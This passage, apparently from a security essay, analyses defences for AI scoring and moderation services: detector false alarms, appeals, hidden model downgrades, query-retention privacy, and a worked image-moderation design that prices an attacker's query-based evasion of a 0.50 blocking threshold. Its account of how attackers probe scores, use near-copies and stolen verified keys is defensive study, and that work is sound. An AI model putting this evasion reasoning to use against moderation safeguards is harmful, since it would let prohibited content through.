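Catching every attack would raise the share of attackers among flagged users to only 9.1 percent, while reducing false alarms to 0.01 percent would raise it to 49 percent. Adding a second, independent test of the same quality would do even better, since only about 900 attackers and ten honest users would fail both. But the tests are unlikely to be independent, because a developer who repeats queries for good reasons would probably fail both.

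False alarms also accumulate for each user. Someone who has one session a day, each with a 0.1 percent risk of a false alarm, has a 31 percent chance of at least one within a year, if the alarms are independent. If the service closed every flagged account, it would shut out more than ten honest users for each attacker. The detector is better suited to triggering a mild response, such as giving less precise scores or asking users to verify their identity.

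### Appeals and silent downgrades

Appeals can correct some of these mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. About 3.5 percent of the bans led to an appeal, and about 11 percent of the appeals succeeded. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because fraudsters with thousands of accounts may not bother to appeal and some honest users give up. The bans also cover many kinds of violation besides probing.

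If human reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 10,950 flags in the example, the work would take 1,825 hours a month, or about 11 full-time jobs.

Users can only appeal a decision they know about. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that AI researchers objected and that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces a post in which Anthropic explained that attackers can probe visible safeguards, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms.

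Hiding the switch to a weaker model makes sense for limiting the optimization signal, since a visible switch reveals as much as a refusal. But a researcher who unknowingly gets answers from the weaker model may blame their own code or publish wrong results.

### The privacy cost of query histories

Similarity checks work only if the service stores earlier queries, which may contain medical records, legal advice or unpublished code. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a June 2026 rule that required business customers who wanted its strongest models to let the company keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Its staff could read the stored conversations only in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system logged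 each access.

Anthropic had expected its data retention rule to be unpopular, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not use the models because of the rule, and that Microsoft restricted its own internal use. Anthropic dropped the rule in September.

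Both companies have since turned to designs in which customers control the stored data. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated checks look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Customers can share more if they appeal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends its flags to the customer, whose own staff review them. Review by the customer should work well against someone who has stolen an employee's login, but less well if the customer is the attacker. It is also unclear how either system would find an attack spread across several unrelated customers, each with their own storage and encryption keys.

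A service could store less by keeping only fingerprints, as Blacklight does, but a provider that already had a particular photograph could still check whether a customer had submitted it.

### A map from official statistics

Statistical offices have a method for comparing this kind of loss with the protection it provides. *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller and Stokes, 2001) applied an early version to a US survey of schools. *Database Security and Confidentiality* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2004) developed it further as the R-U confidentiality map, which plots disclosure risk (R) against data utility (U). Each setting of a protective method is a point on the map, and changing the setting traces a curve.

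In their example, an office wants to release the salaries of 1,000 teachers with random noise added. The salaries have a standard deviation σ of $13,300, and the noise has a variance of λ²σ². A snooper who knows which record belongs to a certain teacher reads off the noisy salary, while an honest researcher estimates the average salary. Duncan and colleagues define both R and U as one divided by the mean squared error, which gives

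R = 1/(λ²σ²) and U = n/((1 + λ²)σ²),

where n is the number of records. If the snooper's typical error has to be at least $5,000, λ² must be about 0.14. The standard error of the researcher's average then rises only from about $421 to $449.

Their second example shows that an office can sometimes restore utility by publishing the noise level, λ². A researcher who knows λ² can correct for how noise weakens the apparent relation between two variables. In one case, the correction roughly doubled the utility, while the measured risk stayed the same.

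To draw such a map for an AI service, we can put the number of queries an attacker needs on the horizontal axis and honest users' loss on the vertical one. Good settings are at the lower right, where attacks take many queries and honest users lose little. A provider can discard any setting if another forces attackers to make at least as many queries and causes less loss. The number of queries should be that of the most efficient known attack, including attacks designed for the specific defence. Different users need separate curves, because noise that hardly affects someone who wants a label may make the scores useless to a developer who calibrates them.

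*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) warns that many intuitive measures of risk underestimate it and leave data vulnerable. Estimates of how many queries an attack needs could easily understate risk in the same way, since nobody can be sure of knowing the most efficient attack.

### One design for an image-moderation service

The following example combines rounding, persistent noise, a similarity check and a query budget. The service scores pictures from 0 to 1 for prohibited content, and its customers block every picture with a reported score of 0.50 or more. All the numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration:

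- The attacker has a picture with a true score of 0.90 and has to lower it to 0.50. Each step is a choice between two opposite changes, one of which lowers the score by 0.004 while the other raises it by 0.004. The attacker therefore needs 100 steps of net progress.
- The limit on visible changes allows 147 steps. With noisy scores, the attacker therefore has to choose correctly about 84 percent of the time.
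- The service rounds scores down to a multiple of 0.05. Without noise, only 16 percent of pairs fall on different sides of a rounding edge and so reveal the direction.
- The noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 and depends on the exact picture. The attacker can get new errors by submitting near-copies.
- The similarity check recognises half of the attacker's queries and answers them with stored scores. The attacker notices this and sends replacements.
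- Each account has a budget of 1,000 queries. An account costs $10, a query costs 0.1 cents, and the service can't link accounts.
- Around the threshold, each range of 0.01 in the true score contains 0.1 percent of all honest pictures. The similarity check also causes wrong decisions on 0.02 percent of honest pictures.

| Controls | Queries | Accounts | Attacker's cost | Wrong decisions on honest pictures |
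|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1 | $10 | 0% |
| Budget | 200 | 1 | $10 | 0% |
| Rounding | 1,250 | 1 | $11 | 0% |
| Noise | 14,700 | 1 | $25 | 0.32% |
| Noise and rounding | 16,600 | 1 | $27 | 0.32% |
| Noise, rounding and similarity check | 33,200 | 1 | $43 | 0.34% |
| All four | 33,200 | 34 | $373 | 0.34% |
| All except rounding | 29,400 | 30 | $329 | 0.34% |

Noise and the budget strengthen each other. The budget alone doesn't hinder the attack, because the whole attack fits within one account's budget. Noise alone multiplies the number of queries by about 74, but this adds less than $15 because queries are cheap. With both in place, the attacker has to pay for many accounts. The similarity check doubles the number of queries, which roughly doubles the number of accounts.

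Rounding adds little protection when scores are already noisy. Alone, it multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs by about six, and by much less if the attacker works at the edges where the rounded score changes. Added to noise, it increases the number by only 13 percent, because the noise keeps pushing scores across those edges and the attacker can average the results. Persistent noise also overlaps with the similarity check, since both give the same answer to an exactly repeated query.

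Persistent noise also helps the attacker in a way not shown in the table. A picture with a true score of 0.58 has about a 1 in 44 chance of a reported score below 0.50, and that error is permanent. An attacker who tries a few dozen near-copies of such a picture could skip about a fifth of the steps.

With all four controls in place, changing the noise gives three points on the map. The last row shows a variant that also returns an exact decision, "allowed" or "blocked", so noise no longer causes wrong decisions.

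| Design | Attacker's cost | Wrong decisions on honest pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.02 | $131 | 0.18% |
| Noise of 0.04 | $373 | 0.34% |
| Noise of 0.08 | $1,341 | 0.66% |
| Noise of 0.02 with exact decisions | $110 | 0.02% |

Doubling the noise roughly triples or quadruples the attacker's cost and almost doubles the errors. The last row assumes a label-only attack takes 5,000 queries, or 10,000 with the similarity check. The attacker can then ignore the scores, so more noise would not raise the cost above $110. A provider might still prefer this variant to the first row, because it is almost as expensive to attack and causes a ninth of the errors.

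Publishing the noise level helps here too. Customers who know that the noise is 0.04 can have a person check every picture with a reported score from 0.40 to 0.55. These are about 2 percent of all pictures, and checking them would catch more than 99 percent of the wrong decisions that the noise causes.

None of these settings protects against an attacker with a good surrogate. Such an attacker may need only a few queries, in which case the attack costs about $10 in every row of both tables.

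### Finer answers for verified users

Honest users lose less if the provider applies the controls only to customers who haven't proved their identity. This is a form of tiered access, in which verified customers get finer answers or higher limits. Suppose verified businesses submit 80 percent of the honest pictures and get exact scores, with no budget or similarity check. If the provider adds noise of 0.04 to everyone else's scores, wrong decisions fall from 0.34 percent to about 0.07 percent of all honest pictures.

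The attacker can now also obtain a verified account and send 200 queries. If that costs more than $373, the design protects as well as before. If a stolen key costs $50, the attack costs about $50, however much noise the other customers have to accept. A single verified account can also serve many attacks. A $1,000 account used for 100 pictures costs about $10 per picture, the same as with no controls. The provider therefore still has to monitor verified accounts, which reduces those customers' privacy.

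AI companies already use such tiers. Willing reports that Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 generally but restricts Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, describes the two as the same model with different safeguards and reports that Fable scored 55.8 percent on a test of computer tasks and Mythos 60.9 percent. If those figures are right, the stricter safeguards lower the score of the model ordinary users get by about five percentage points on that test. Tiers can also be less formal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company uses signals of an account's trustworthiness to reduce wrongful blocks.

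Verification is easiest for established companies. A student or an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and a provider that decides who qualifies can turn away its critics. Charnock and colleagues propose standard levels of access for outside evaluators, from queries alone to full access to the model's internals. These standards would make it easier to see when a company gives an auditor less access than the risks require.
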